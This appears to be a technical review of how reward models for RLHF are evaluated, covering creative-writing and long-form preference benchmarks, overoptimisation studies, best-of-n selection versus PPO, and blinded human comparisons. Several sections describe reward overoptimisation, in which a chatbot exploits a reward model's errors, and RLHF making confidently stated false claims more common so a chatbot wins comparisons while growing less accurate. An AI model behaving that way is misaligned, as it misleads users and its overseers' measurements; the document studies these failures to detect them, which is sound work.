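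Blinded human comparisons are the better test when good answers differ in several ways that people have to weigh against each other. For example, one travel plan may get a museum's opening time wrong but suit a family with small children, while another has every fact right but is exhausting. Checking the facts can't settle which plan is better. *UXBench Pro* (2026) argues that RewardBench 2 and similar tests mainly measure correctness or usefulness for training rather than what different users prefer.

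A developer choosing a reward model for a general chatbot needs both kinds of test and should report the results separately, because in an average a good score on taste would offset missed errors. It would also help to have people compare some of the constructed pairs blind, first without help and then with time and sources to check the claims. People who choose the wrong answer only in the first round missed the error, while those who still choose it after checking care more about something else in the answer.

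## Creative writing and other long answers

Tests on creative writing have produced some of the lowest scores for reward models. A low score may mean that people disagree with each other, which limits how high any reward model can score, or that people largely agree and the reward model fails to predict their preferences. A better reward model would help only in the second case.

### Why long answers are harder to compare

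A long answer has more qualities to weigh against each other. Suppose three readers with different priorities rank three stories:

| Reader cares most about | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| An original idea | A | B | C |
| Good prose | B | C | A |
| A satisfying ending | C | A | B |

Two of the three readers prefer story A to story B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A scalar reward model has to rank the stories in a single order, so it must disagree with the majority on at least one of these pairs. A generative reward model that compares two stories at a time could match the majority on all three. Such cycles may be rare, and they can arise only if readers' priorities conflict.

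Mistakes are also harder to find in a long text. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 write answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (a token is usually a word or part of one). They inserted false or harmful statements into one copy of each answer, about one per 1,000 tokens, and similar but true or harmless statements at the same points in another copy. GPT-4o became less accurate at picking the copy without errors as the answers grew longer, and it did worst when the errors were in the middle. A scalar model from the Skywork series handled longer answers better, but it was best at detecting errors near the end.

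Human readers get tired and may skim long answers. For *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), Chen, Dong and colleagues spent about $2,260 on expert ratings of 640 research reports, or about $3.50 each. The reports averaged 10,000 tokens, roughly 7,500 English words, which take about half an hour to read. If one expert read each report in full, the pay came to about $7 an hour. The researchers call the rate fair, but anyone paid by the report would earn much more per hour by skimming.

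Length alone doesn't make people disagree, though. *From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on writing requests with five requirements each, covering content, style, format and length. DeepSeek-R1 wrote one answer to the full request and four more to versions with one, two, three and four requirements missing. The correct ranking places an answer higher if it was written to more of the requirements. Human annotators' rankings had a correlation of 0.957 with the correct one, which means they put about 98% of pairs in the right order. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.754, or about 88% of pairs.

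The 10-point gap comes from the reward model's errors, since people had little trouble judging the same answers. But this test, called WEval, measures whether an answer follows instructions, which is only part of what readers want. For example, someone might prefer a poem that ignores the requested rhyme scheme.

### Expert judgements of creative writing

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the part of human preference that is a matter of taste. Their test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of answers. The requests span 51 categories in eight genres, from poems and fantasy stories to cover letters and product manuals. Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every request. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request.

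Eleven experts, four for English and seven for Chinese, trained for eight hours and then scored answers individually, from 0 for incoherent or irrelevant text to 3 for creative work of publishable quality. A pair of answers entered the test if at least two of three experts favoured the same answer, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too different.

The two-out-of-three rule is a weak filter. Unless an expert gives both answers the same score, at least two of the three must favour the same answer, so the rule can remove only pairs with such a tie. Most of the filtering probably comes from the one-point gap. Ying and colleagues measured agreement among the experts during training but don't report the result.

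| Type of model | Number tested | English accuracy | Chinese accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 4 | 47–63% | 51–56% | 52.7% |
| Generative reward models | 3 | 57–82% | 50–73% | 64.6% |
| LLM judges | 14 | 46–69% | 42–63% | 53.9% |

The best model, the generative reward model RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, matched 81.8% of the English labels and 73.3% of the Chinese ones. Unless some of the test data leaked into its training, the human ceiling must be at least about that high, so disagreement among the experts can't explain why the scalar models did little better than guessing.

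Ying and colleagues also report large differences between genres, but some of them are probably based on very few pairs. AceMath-7B, a scalar model, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores in the study are multiples of 1/11, so there were probably only 11 pairs, of which AceMath got two right. The role-playing scores fit 13 pairs, of which it got eight right. A model that guessed would get two or fewer of 11 pairs right about 3% of the time. If 21 models guessed independently, the chance that at least one would score that low is about 50%.

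The result for English scripts is harder to dismiss, because 13 of the 14 LLM judges scored below 50% and three scored only 17.4%. However, they all judged the same pairs (about 23, by the same arithmetic), so a few odd pairs could have lowered all their scores. The judges may also share preferences about scripts that differ from the experts'.

### Did the reward models learn only to spot errors?

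Ying and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly teach reward models to detect objective errors rather than to recognise good writing. They point out that reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, where many wrong answers contain errors, but only 52.7% on their own test, from which they had filtered out such errors.

This comparison can't establish the cause, because the two tests also differ in their prompts, the length of the answers and the source of the labels. A better experiment would insert errors into some of the same stories. If the reward models caught these errors but still couldn't predict the experts' choices between the original stories, the conclusion would be much more convincing.

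The filtered pairs also still differed in ways other than taste. In the English pairs, the preferred answers averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long answers account for much of this gap, but the medians also differ, at 962 and 792. The experts' scoring guide covered grammar, how well an answer followed the request and, for non-fiction, factual accuracy. A score of 1 could mean that an answer was in the wrong language or used words awkwardly, and the rejected Chinese answers averaged 1.1.

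Many rejected answers may therefore have had flaws that a good error detector could have caught. If so, the scalar models' low scores suggest that they missed errors as well as good writing. One of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had already scored slightly below chance on RM-Bench when the wrong answer was better presented.

The results also depend on which models were tested. AceMath's developers built it to score mathematics, so its failure on poetry is weak evidence about reward models trained for general use. Its English scores are also identical to those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B in seven of the eight genres, which may be a copying error. RM-Mistral-7B, another scalar model, scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, which is clearly better than chance because the margin of error is less than 3 points.

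The evidence for generative reward models is weaker than the abstract suggests. The 81.8% that the abstract reports for them is one model's score in English. The other two generative models also write out their reasoning before choosing, but they scored between 50% and 63%. Among the LLM judges, models with more advanced reasoning were no more accurate than the others.

### Reddit votes and the LitBench study

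*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reached much higher agreement by training reward models on stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. The researchers paired stories written to the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as preferred.

Votes depend on more than quality, since a story posted earlier has more time to collect them. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the newer story had more votes. They also required each story to have at least 10 votes and the two vote counts to differ by at least 25%. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won about equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. All the test stories were posted later than the training stories.

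The best scalar and generative reward models both agreed with the votes on 78% of the test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge, reached 73%. *UniCreative* reports a higher figure, 80.7%, for its own generative reward model, apparently on the same test. (*UniCreative* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same score as Fein and colleagues do.)

The filters seem to help. A small reward model trained without matching for posting time levelled off at 65%, and one trained without balancing for length at 70%, although both had many more training pairs. Part of the benefit arises because the test pairs had passed through the same filters.

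In a further test on new stories, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the scalar reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Forty-six crowd workers from the US and UK compared the two, with 10 to 13 judging each pair. They chose the story the model had picked as best 57% of the time and the one it had picked as worst 41% of the time.

Leaving out the remaining 2%, the favourite won 58% of the choices. That is a small lead for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories, where the reward model ought to be most reliable. But two very different situations could produce it:

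| | Readers are divided | Reward model is often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who prefer the more popular story in each pair | 58% | 90% |
| Pairs in which the reward model favours that story | 100% | 60% |
| Choices that match the reward model | 58% | 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58% |

In the first situation, the reward model picks the better story every time, so no other model could do better. In the second, readers largely agree, and the reward model picks the worse story in two pairs out of five. The overall percentage is the same in both cases, but we can tell them apart by looking at the votes on individual pairs. If 11 people judged each pair, most votes would be close in the first case, while splits such as 10 to 1 would be common in the second.

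The result is also imprecise, because the study used only 40 prompts. If the favourite's share of the votes typically varied by 20 points from one prompt to another, the margin of error would be about ±6 points. The lead is too small to support Fein and colleagues' claim that the study confirms their reward models consistently match human preferences.

### Why the scores differ so much

A third test helps explain the gap between WritingPreferenceBench and LitBench. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) asked professional screenwriters to compare two continuations of a story, given its characters, earlier events and an outline of what should happen next. Their test has 500 pairs. The table shows the best result for each type of model on each test.

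| Test | Source of labels | Models trained on similar pairs? | Scalar | Generative | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPreferenceBench (English) | Trained experts | No | 62.6% | 81.8% | 68.7% |
| LitBench | Reddit votes | Yes | 78% | 78% | 73% |
| Screenwriters' test | Professional screenwriters | Yes | 54.1% | 68.3% | 62.0% |

(The training column applies only to the reward models.)

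Training on the same kind of story probably accounts for much of LitBench's 78%. Before training, small language models of similar size agreed with the Reddit votes only about 58–60% of the time.

But training can't be the whole explanation, because untrained judges also do better on LitBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% there, while its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 62% on the screenwriters' pairs and 56% on the English pairs in WritingPreferenceBench. The labels or the pairs must differ in difficulty, or the judges' instructions must matter. Fein and colleagues tried several prompts, some of which asked the judge to predict which story would get more votes on Reddit, and kept the most accurate. The judges on WritingPreferenceBench all received the same prompt, which asked about creativity, style and emotional effect.

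The source of the labels probably matters a lot. A Reddit score combines the reactions of at least 10 readers, and often many more, so one reader's unusual taste has little influence, whereas one of three experts can decide a label. The minimum gap in votes also excludes pairs of stories with similar scores. But Reddit readers can see how many votes a story has, and may vote the same way.

Amateur writers on Reddit probably also vary more in skill than 20 recent language models do, which would make the better story in a pair easier to identify. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs, they found many of the losing stories dry or confusing.

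The screenwriters' test shows that training on similar stories doesn't guarantee good results. The scalar model scored only 54.1% after this training, while a generative model built from the same 32-billion-parameter base scored 68.3%. The low score may be partly due to a lack of human data, since Li and colleagues had just over 4,000 pairs labelled by screenwriters, less than a tenth of what LitBench offers for training. They also added pairs labelled by other language models, and it isn't clear how many of the screenwriters' choices the scalar model learned from. The 14-point gap may therefore have little to do with written reasoning.

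Testing the LitBench-trained reward models on the other two tests would help distinguish between these explanations. High scores would suggest that the models had learned something general about good stories, while scores near 50% would suggest that they had mostly learned what users of one Reddit forum like.

### Research reports and other factual answers

A research report contains facts that can be checked, but it must also cover the right topics in a sensible order and answer the question. Chen and colleagues tested LLM judges against expert labels on six sets of long texts, including research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews and some pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. The judges' accuracy averaged 56.4% across all models and settings. This is further above chance than it seems, because a judge had to match ties exactly and a failure to return a verdict counted as an error.

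In one example, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long and explained the software at length, but it included only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. The model seems to have rewarded the amount of material on the general subject, a mistake a lay reader could easily make too.

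In two of the sets, the four strongest judges became less accurate as reports and surveys grew longer. This did not happen on creative writing, where some did better on the longest pairs. The reason may be that a longer report gives a judge more claims to check, while a longer story gives it more evidence of the writer's skill.

Expert labels on long factual answers may be unreliable too. In the small recheck of the Chinese legal test described earlier, law students disagreed on about a third of the legal-analysis pairs.

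Some tests avoid this problem by using models instead of people to judge the answers. For most of Long-form RewardBench, GPT-4o scored the answers against criteria it had written, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked that the chosen answer beat three others. The best reward model on the writing prompts agreed with these labels 83.1% of the time. But GPT-4o itself agreed with them only 56.9% of the time when asked to pick the best of the four answers directly. The labels may therefore depend heavily on the scoring method, and high accuracy on them is poor evidence of agreement with people.

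Long-RewardBench, despite the similar name, tests long inputs instead of long answers. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave generative reward models a question, up to 128,000 tokens of source text and two or more answers. In the two tasks they examined closely, accuracy was high with less than 1,000 tokens of source text but below 50% at 4,000. Some errors occurred because the model didn't give its verdict in the required format. Automatic measures, such as how many words an answer shares with a reference summary, determined which answer counted as correct, so this test doesn't measure human preference either. The results do suggest that a reward model may have trouble judging a report that it has to check against long sources.

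### Possible remedies

Giving judges separate criteria helps with some kinds of writing. In tests by Chen and colleagues, written criteria raised average accuracy on one set of research reports from 54.8% to 70.8%. Average accuracy barely changed on creative writing, from 57.7% to 57.8%, and fell from 58% to 49% on the content of scientific surveys. Criteria seem to work best when experts can say in advance what a good answer must contain. Someone still has to decide how to combine the results, such as how much a weak plot counts against good dialogue.

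Comparing answers seems to work better than scoring them one at a time, at least for LLM judges. On Long-form RewardBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the best answer 40.8% of the time when it scored each answer separately, and 73.6% of the time when it saw them together. Separate scores often tied, which counts as a failure on this test. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains models for long-form writing with comparisons instead of individual scores, and reports an agreement of 0.75 between its LLM judge and human judges.

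Asking the judge twice, with the answers in each order, can identify less reliable verdicts. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict changed on 62% of the creative-writing pairs. Each changed verdict scores half a point, so its overall accuracy of 58.4% implies that it was right on about 72% of the other pairs, assuming it called no ties. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Kimi-K2.6's verdict changed on only 10.6% of pairs, and by the same calculation it was right on just 57% of the rest.

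Annotators could also compare long answers passage by passage. This should make factual errors easier to find, since GPT-4o detected the inserted errors more reliably in shorter texts. It would suit two reports with the same sections but work badly for stories, which rarely have matching passages and often depend on the whole for their effect. Fein and colleagues noticed that winning stories often had an unexpected twist, and a reader who sees only the last page can't tell that a twist is unexpected. Splitting a report also hides contradictions between its sections. Annotators could judge passages for accuracy and the whole text for everything else.

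Expert raters are worth the cost when a good answer requires knowledge that most readers lack, as in the catalyst example. Their value is less clear for fiction. Screenwriters may notice weak dialogue that other readers miss, but they may also value things that other readers don't care about. A developer whose users write stories for fun needs to know what those users like. Asking experts and ordinary readers to judge the same few hundred pairs would show how much the choice of raters matters.

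Using more raters per pair makes the label a better guide to what most people prefer and shows how divided they are, but it is expensive for long texts. A developer could use large panels on a small sample of pairs to estimate the human ceiling and spend the rest of the budget on more prompts.

Evidence is mixed on whether models judge writing better when they write out their reasons. Li and colleagues got their best results from a model that explains its choice, but Fein and colleagues found that training their generative model to reason in writing first lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. Their model learned from explanations by GPT-4.1, which was right only 70% of the time on LitBench. Li and colleagues took their explanations from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but kept only those that led to the screenwriters' choice whichever story came first. The quality of the explanations may therefore matter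 more than whether a model writes them.

The screenwriters who labeled the test set explained each choice, so when a reward model gets a pair wrong, a researcher can check whether it failed to penalize a plot hole or only scored a different style higher. An explanation can also show that the screenwriter misread the story, in which case the label is wrong and the reward model may have been right.

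## Whether agreement predicts what people prefer after selection or training

A developer who picks a reward model for its pairwise accuracy will then use it to select high-scoring answers. Accuracy tests count overrating and underrating an answer as equally bad, but selection discards the underrated answers and passes the overrated ones on to users.

### How selection magnifies errors

In a simple example, the quality of a chatbot's answers to a prompt follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward score is the quality plus a random error with the same spread. If people always choose the better answer, this reward model has a pairwise accuracy of 75%. The highest-scoring of 16 answers has an average score of 2.5 but an average quality of 1.25, and the rest of the score comes from random error.

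Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the general rule for errors of this kind. When quality and error both average zero,

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Under this rule a higher score always means higher expected quality, so sampling more answers can waste money but can't make the result worse. For quality to fall, the errors must follow another pattern, such as a rare flaw that the reward model scores above everything else.

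### Overoptimisation

Quality did fall in experiments by Gao and colleagues. They call the point at which raising the reward score further makes the real objective worse "overoptimisation". Measuring this with people would have taken too many labels, so they instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on 90% of these pairs and then optimised a language model against each one.

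They used best-of-n and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF that limits how far each update can move the language model. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's own score kept rising.

The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the optimised system writes every answer as often as the original did, and it grows as the two drift apart. For best-of-n,

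KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores:

Best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

PPO: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β the strength of the later decline. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-16 gains 0.99. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and drops to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000.

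Larger reward models and more training pairs both gave higher gold scores. The researchers suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data. This would support the use of stored pairs to test reward models, but the researchers describe their evidence as weak. A penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

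Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the gain in quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't add to the maximum gain and may just exploit the reward model's errors. The logarithm grows slowly. With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the maximum by only about 11%.

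The theory assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others', so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models are useful because they generalise to new answers. Even so, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters.

Both studies used a learned model in place of people. In the main experiments, that model always preferred whichever answer it scored higher, so the labels had none of the disagreement found among human annotators. The curves show that overoptimisation can happen, but a developer can't use them to predict when real users will start to like the answers less.

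### Nine reward models and a public vote

Frick and colleagues asked people for their preferences. They collected 8,000 prompts: 7,000 from Chatbot Arena and 500 each from two sets of exam and mathematics questions. One chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and nine reward models scored all 128,000 answers. The researchers then built a training set from each reward model's scores by pairing, for each prompt, the highest-scored answer with another drawn at random from that model's ranking.

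The researchers trained nine copies of the chatbot, one on each set, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model itself:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P_new(chosen) / P_old(chosen)) − log(P_new(rejected) / P_old(rejected))])

P_new is the probability that the model in training would write the answer, and P_old is the probability that the original model would. σ is the Bradley–Terry probability function, and β is a constant unrelated to the β in the earlier formulas. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The reward model's only role is to choose the pairs before training begins.

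The nine trained chatbots then competed on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names, along with three unmodified Llama models. Visitors cast 12,190 votes in six days. The last column below gives each reward model's average accuracy on separate pairs of answers, one of which was verifiably correct.

| Reward model used in training | Chatbot's score | 95% interval | Accuracy on verifiable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
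| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 61% |
| None (the original chatbot) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56% |
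| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 61% |

The best chatbot scored 38 points above the original, which corresponds to winning about 55% of contests against it. Only the top four chatbots have intervals entirely above the original's. Four others scored slightly below the original. They may not be worse, but there is no sign that the training helped them.

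Pairwise accuracy on the public votes was the best predictor of these scores. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the final results. Agreement with voters on the ranking of chatbots had almost no correlation with the scores. For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked chatbots almost exactly as voters did, but the chatbot trained with it scored slightly below the original. The ability to rank chatbots probably didn't help in this kind of training because every pair came from one chatbot.

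Scores on the first RewardBench were negatively correlated with the outcome. But Frick and colleagues had picked popular models with high RewardBench scores, and a test is bound to look less useful when the models being compared all have high scores on it.

A reward model's scores on its weakest prompt types also predicted the result better than its average score did. Emphasising those types raised the correlation for accuracy from 0.77 to as much as 0.80. The researchers suggest that a language model can exploit any weak area during training. This explanation is plausible, but the difference means little with nine reward models.

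Nine outcomes are too few to establish much about any of these predictors. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the interval around a correlation of zero reaches almost 0.7. The researchers also compared seven statistics on seven groups of prompts against the same nine outcomes, so the strongest correlation would probably be weaker if they repeated the experiment.

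The setting may also have favoured accuracy on public votes, because the test votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes came from the same website. When the researchers adjusted the final scores for length and formatting, accuracy on votes predicted them slightly less well, while accuracy on verifiable pairs predicted them as well as before.

They also trained only one chatbot with one method. All the answers came from the original chatbot, so the reward models never scored answers from a partly trained one. PPO keeps generating new answers during training, which gives it more chances to find ones that a reward model overrates.

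### Selection is easier to predict than PPO

Malik and colleagues tested both selection and training with many more reward models, but measured success by benchmark scores instead of human votes. For selection, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, covering mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The average benchmark score of a reward model's selected answers had a correlation of 0.87 with its score on RewardBench 2.

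With 113 reward models, the correlation is estimated fairly precisely, at roughly 0.82 to 0.91. But the models ranged widely in quality, and a test that separates weak models from strong ones may still rank the best five poorly. The mathematics subset predicted results on mathematics and code well, while the Focus and Ties subsets were less predictive.

Letting a reward model choose from more answers doesn't always improve the result, even on tasks with a right answer. Frick and colleagues had reward models choose among up to 32 answers. On a set of programming problems, many of the models chose worse programs as the number of candidates grew. Two of the nine reward models in the table had already scored below 50% on pairs from this set, so the ordinary accuracy test gave some warning.

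The results of PPO training were much harder to predict. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO. A version trained by DPO on preference data used to train some of the reward models averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced chatbots that scored close to the DPO version. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide any later decline.

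Some high-scoring reward models did badly in PPO because they didn't match the language model being trained. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, even though both descend from the same base model. Training the reward model on a different set of prompts also lowered results. Weakening the drift penalty didn't fix this.

Best-of-n results still tracked the benchmark scores, even though the Tulu model also wrote those answers. The mismatch therefore seems to matter mainly after PPO has started to change what the language model writes. The DPO experiment fits this explanation, because neither reward model scored answers that training had altered, and InternLM2-7B-Reward produced a better Llama chatbot than Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B did despite coming from another model family.

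Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of downloading that reward model. Training a new reward model costs more than choosing one from a leaderboard, and the developer then has to test it.

### Scores that are right but too close together

Accuracy depends only on the order of two scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gap. Take a chatbot that writes a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the push towards the good answer is

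p × (1 − p) × (score of good answer − score of bad answer)

where p is the probability of the good answer. If one reward model gives the answers 1 and 0, the push is 0.25. If another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, the push is 0.005, or 50 times weaker. Both reward models are right every time, but the second teaches much more slowly, and a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model could cancel most of its signal.

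Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that RLHF results depend on how much a reward model's scores vary across a language model's answers, as well as on the reward model's accuracy. When the scores vary little, the training signal is weak. A developer can measure this variance without human labels by scoring several answers to each prompt. Low variance doesn't affect best-of-n selection, which uses only the order of the scores. Some training algorithms rescale the scores for each prompt, which strengthens a weak signal but can also magnify small errors.

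So equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal results. Wen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), which examined how well accuracy predicts the quality of the optimised language model.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A generative reward model can pick the right answer for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues give the example of a user upset about a failed presentation. One answer offers sympathy and a short list of suggestions, and the other lectures on the physiology of anxiety. A reward model that prefers the first because it has bullet points ranks this pair correctly, but using it in RLHF would train the chatbot to use more bullet points.

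The February 2026 study compared two reward models that were almost equally accurate. RRM-32B scored 74.7% on HelpSteer3 and 65.1% on the public votes collected by Frick and colleagues. Qwen3-14B scored 74.1% and 65.2%. The researchers used each to train the same chatbot with PPO. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the chatbot got much worse on benchmarks when trained with RRM-32B and improved when trained with Qwen3-14B.

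The two reward models differed in the reasons they gave for correct verdicts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each correct verdict and checked whether the reward model's explanation matched it. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with a reason that didn't match, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. On the public votes, the figures were 62.4% and 36.9%. The voters' reasons are unknown, so Gemini had to infer a reason from each vote. On 53 HelpSteer3 cases, Gemini's decisions about whether reasons matched were close to human annotators' decisions.

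Lai and colleagues then correlated both measures with final benchmark results. The correlation was 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy, depending on the test, and 0.92 to 0.96 for the share of pairs with both the right verdict and a matching reason.

This contrast may depend heavily on the failed run. The paper lists final averages for six other reward models, and among these the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. The stricter measure still correlates more strongly on all three tests, but the gap is much smaller. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, and several are versions of one another.

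*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used explanations from the human annotators of HelpSteer3. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. The annotators preferred the second answer for four reasons, including that the first exceeded the limit and never named the game. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second answer. o3's explanation included three of the annotators' reasons, while o3-mini's included none of them and listed the emojis as a strength.

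Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of human reasons that the reward model recovered fell from 25% to 21%, and explanations that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% of all reasons given. When the reward also depended on the reasons, the share recovered rose to 37%. On the creative-writing part of a chatbot benchmark, a language model trained with the reward model that learned from both verdicts and reasons scored 69.1%, against 62.0% with the one trained on verdicts alone.

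During training, the two reward models predicted verdicts almost equally well, but afterwards they scored differently on ordinary accuracy tests. The one trained on reasons scored 87.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 84.9% for the other, and 82.0% compared with 75.7% on another difficult test. A developer who tested both models on harder pairs would have chosen the right one without reading any explanations.

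### When the better judge is the worse teacher

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (October 2026) reported cases in which the more accurate reward model usually gave the worse result. They trained reward models of five sizes to judge stories. One version wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, and the other gave only the verdict. The reasoning version was more accurate on stored pairs at every size.

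They then trained language models by online DPO, in which the current model generates new pairs of stories for the reward model to judge. In seven of eight comparisons, training with the less accurate, verdict-only version of the reward model produced the higher-rated language model. In a separate test, training with a reasoning model that had 79.2% accuracy worked better than training with a later version that had 82.3%.

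But the ratings came from another model, a 32-billion-parameter reference model that Raychev and colleagues had trained on LitBench's Reddit votes. It agreed with 79% of held-out votes on human stories, which doesn't establish that it can judge stories written by a language model after optimisation. It also gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may share preferences with the verdict-only reward models. A different LLM judge preferred the verdict-only writers' stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference. The two versions also differed in training method, so the result is only weak evidence about reasoning itself.

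Another reason for caution is that 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint in one of the verdict-only runs began with the same line.

### Repeating the blinded comparison

The most direct remedy is to repeat the blinded comparison on answers that the reward model selected or that came from a model trained with it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise recommends testing the final system with new human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

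To test best-of-n selection, the developer samples 16 answers to each new prompt and asks people to compare the highest-scoring one with another chosen at random. The reward model always scores the selected answer higher, so the share of people who prefer it is also the reward model's pairwise accuracy on these pairs. This accuracy should be higher than on ordinary pairs because the reward margins are larger. If it is lower, the selected answers probably scored highest because the reward model overrates them.

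The LitBench reward model's agreement with readers fell from 78% on stored pairs to about 58% when it picked the best and worst of 64 new stories. The readers and the kind of story also changed, so the model overrating some stories is only one possible cause. Repeating the test with 4, 16 and 64 answers would help show whether it is the cause. If the reward score keeps rising with more answers while people's preference for the selected answer levels off or falls, the model is increasingly selecting answers it overrates.

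After RLHF or DPO, people can compare the trained chatbot's answers with the original's on the same prompts. Repeating this for several checkpoints shows when training stopped helping, which can't be determined from the reward score. The developer should also score these pairs with the reward model. Low accuracy on the trained chatbot's answers would be a reason to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model.

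Smaller improvements take more comparisons to detect. If the trained chatbot's true win rate is 55% of decisive comparisons, the rate the best one achieved in the experiment by Frick and colleagues, the developer needs about 780 decisive comparisons for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At five minutes each, testing one reward model takes 65 hours of reading, in addition to the training run.

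Testing selection takes less work than testing training because no chatbot has to be trained. A developer could run the selection test on every candidate reward model, then train a chatbot with only the best two or three. When two reward models select the same answer, nobody has to judge it. But good selection doesn't guarantee good PPO results, as the RewardBench 2 study showed with mismatched reward models, so the trained chatbot still needs its own comparison.

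People can also be wrong about the optimised answers. A reward model trained on human choices may fail to penalise errors that annotators miss, such as false claims stated confidently. RLHF can then make those errors more common, so that the chatbot wins more blinded comparisons as it becomes less accurate.

A pairwise comparison also hides repetition across prompts. An annotator who reads one story from each system could like one system's opening line without knowing that 94% of that system's other stories begin with it. Annotators would see the repetition if they were shown ten answers from each system side by side.
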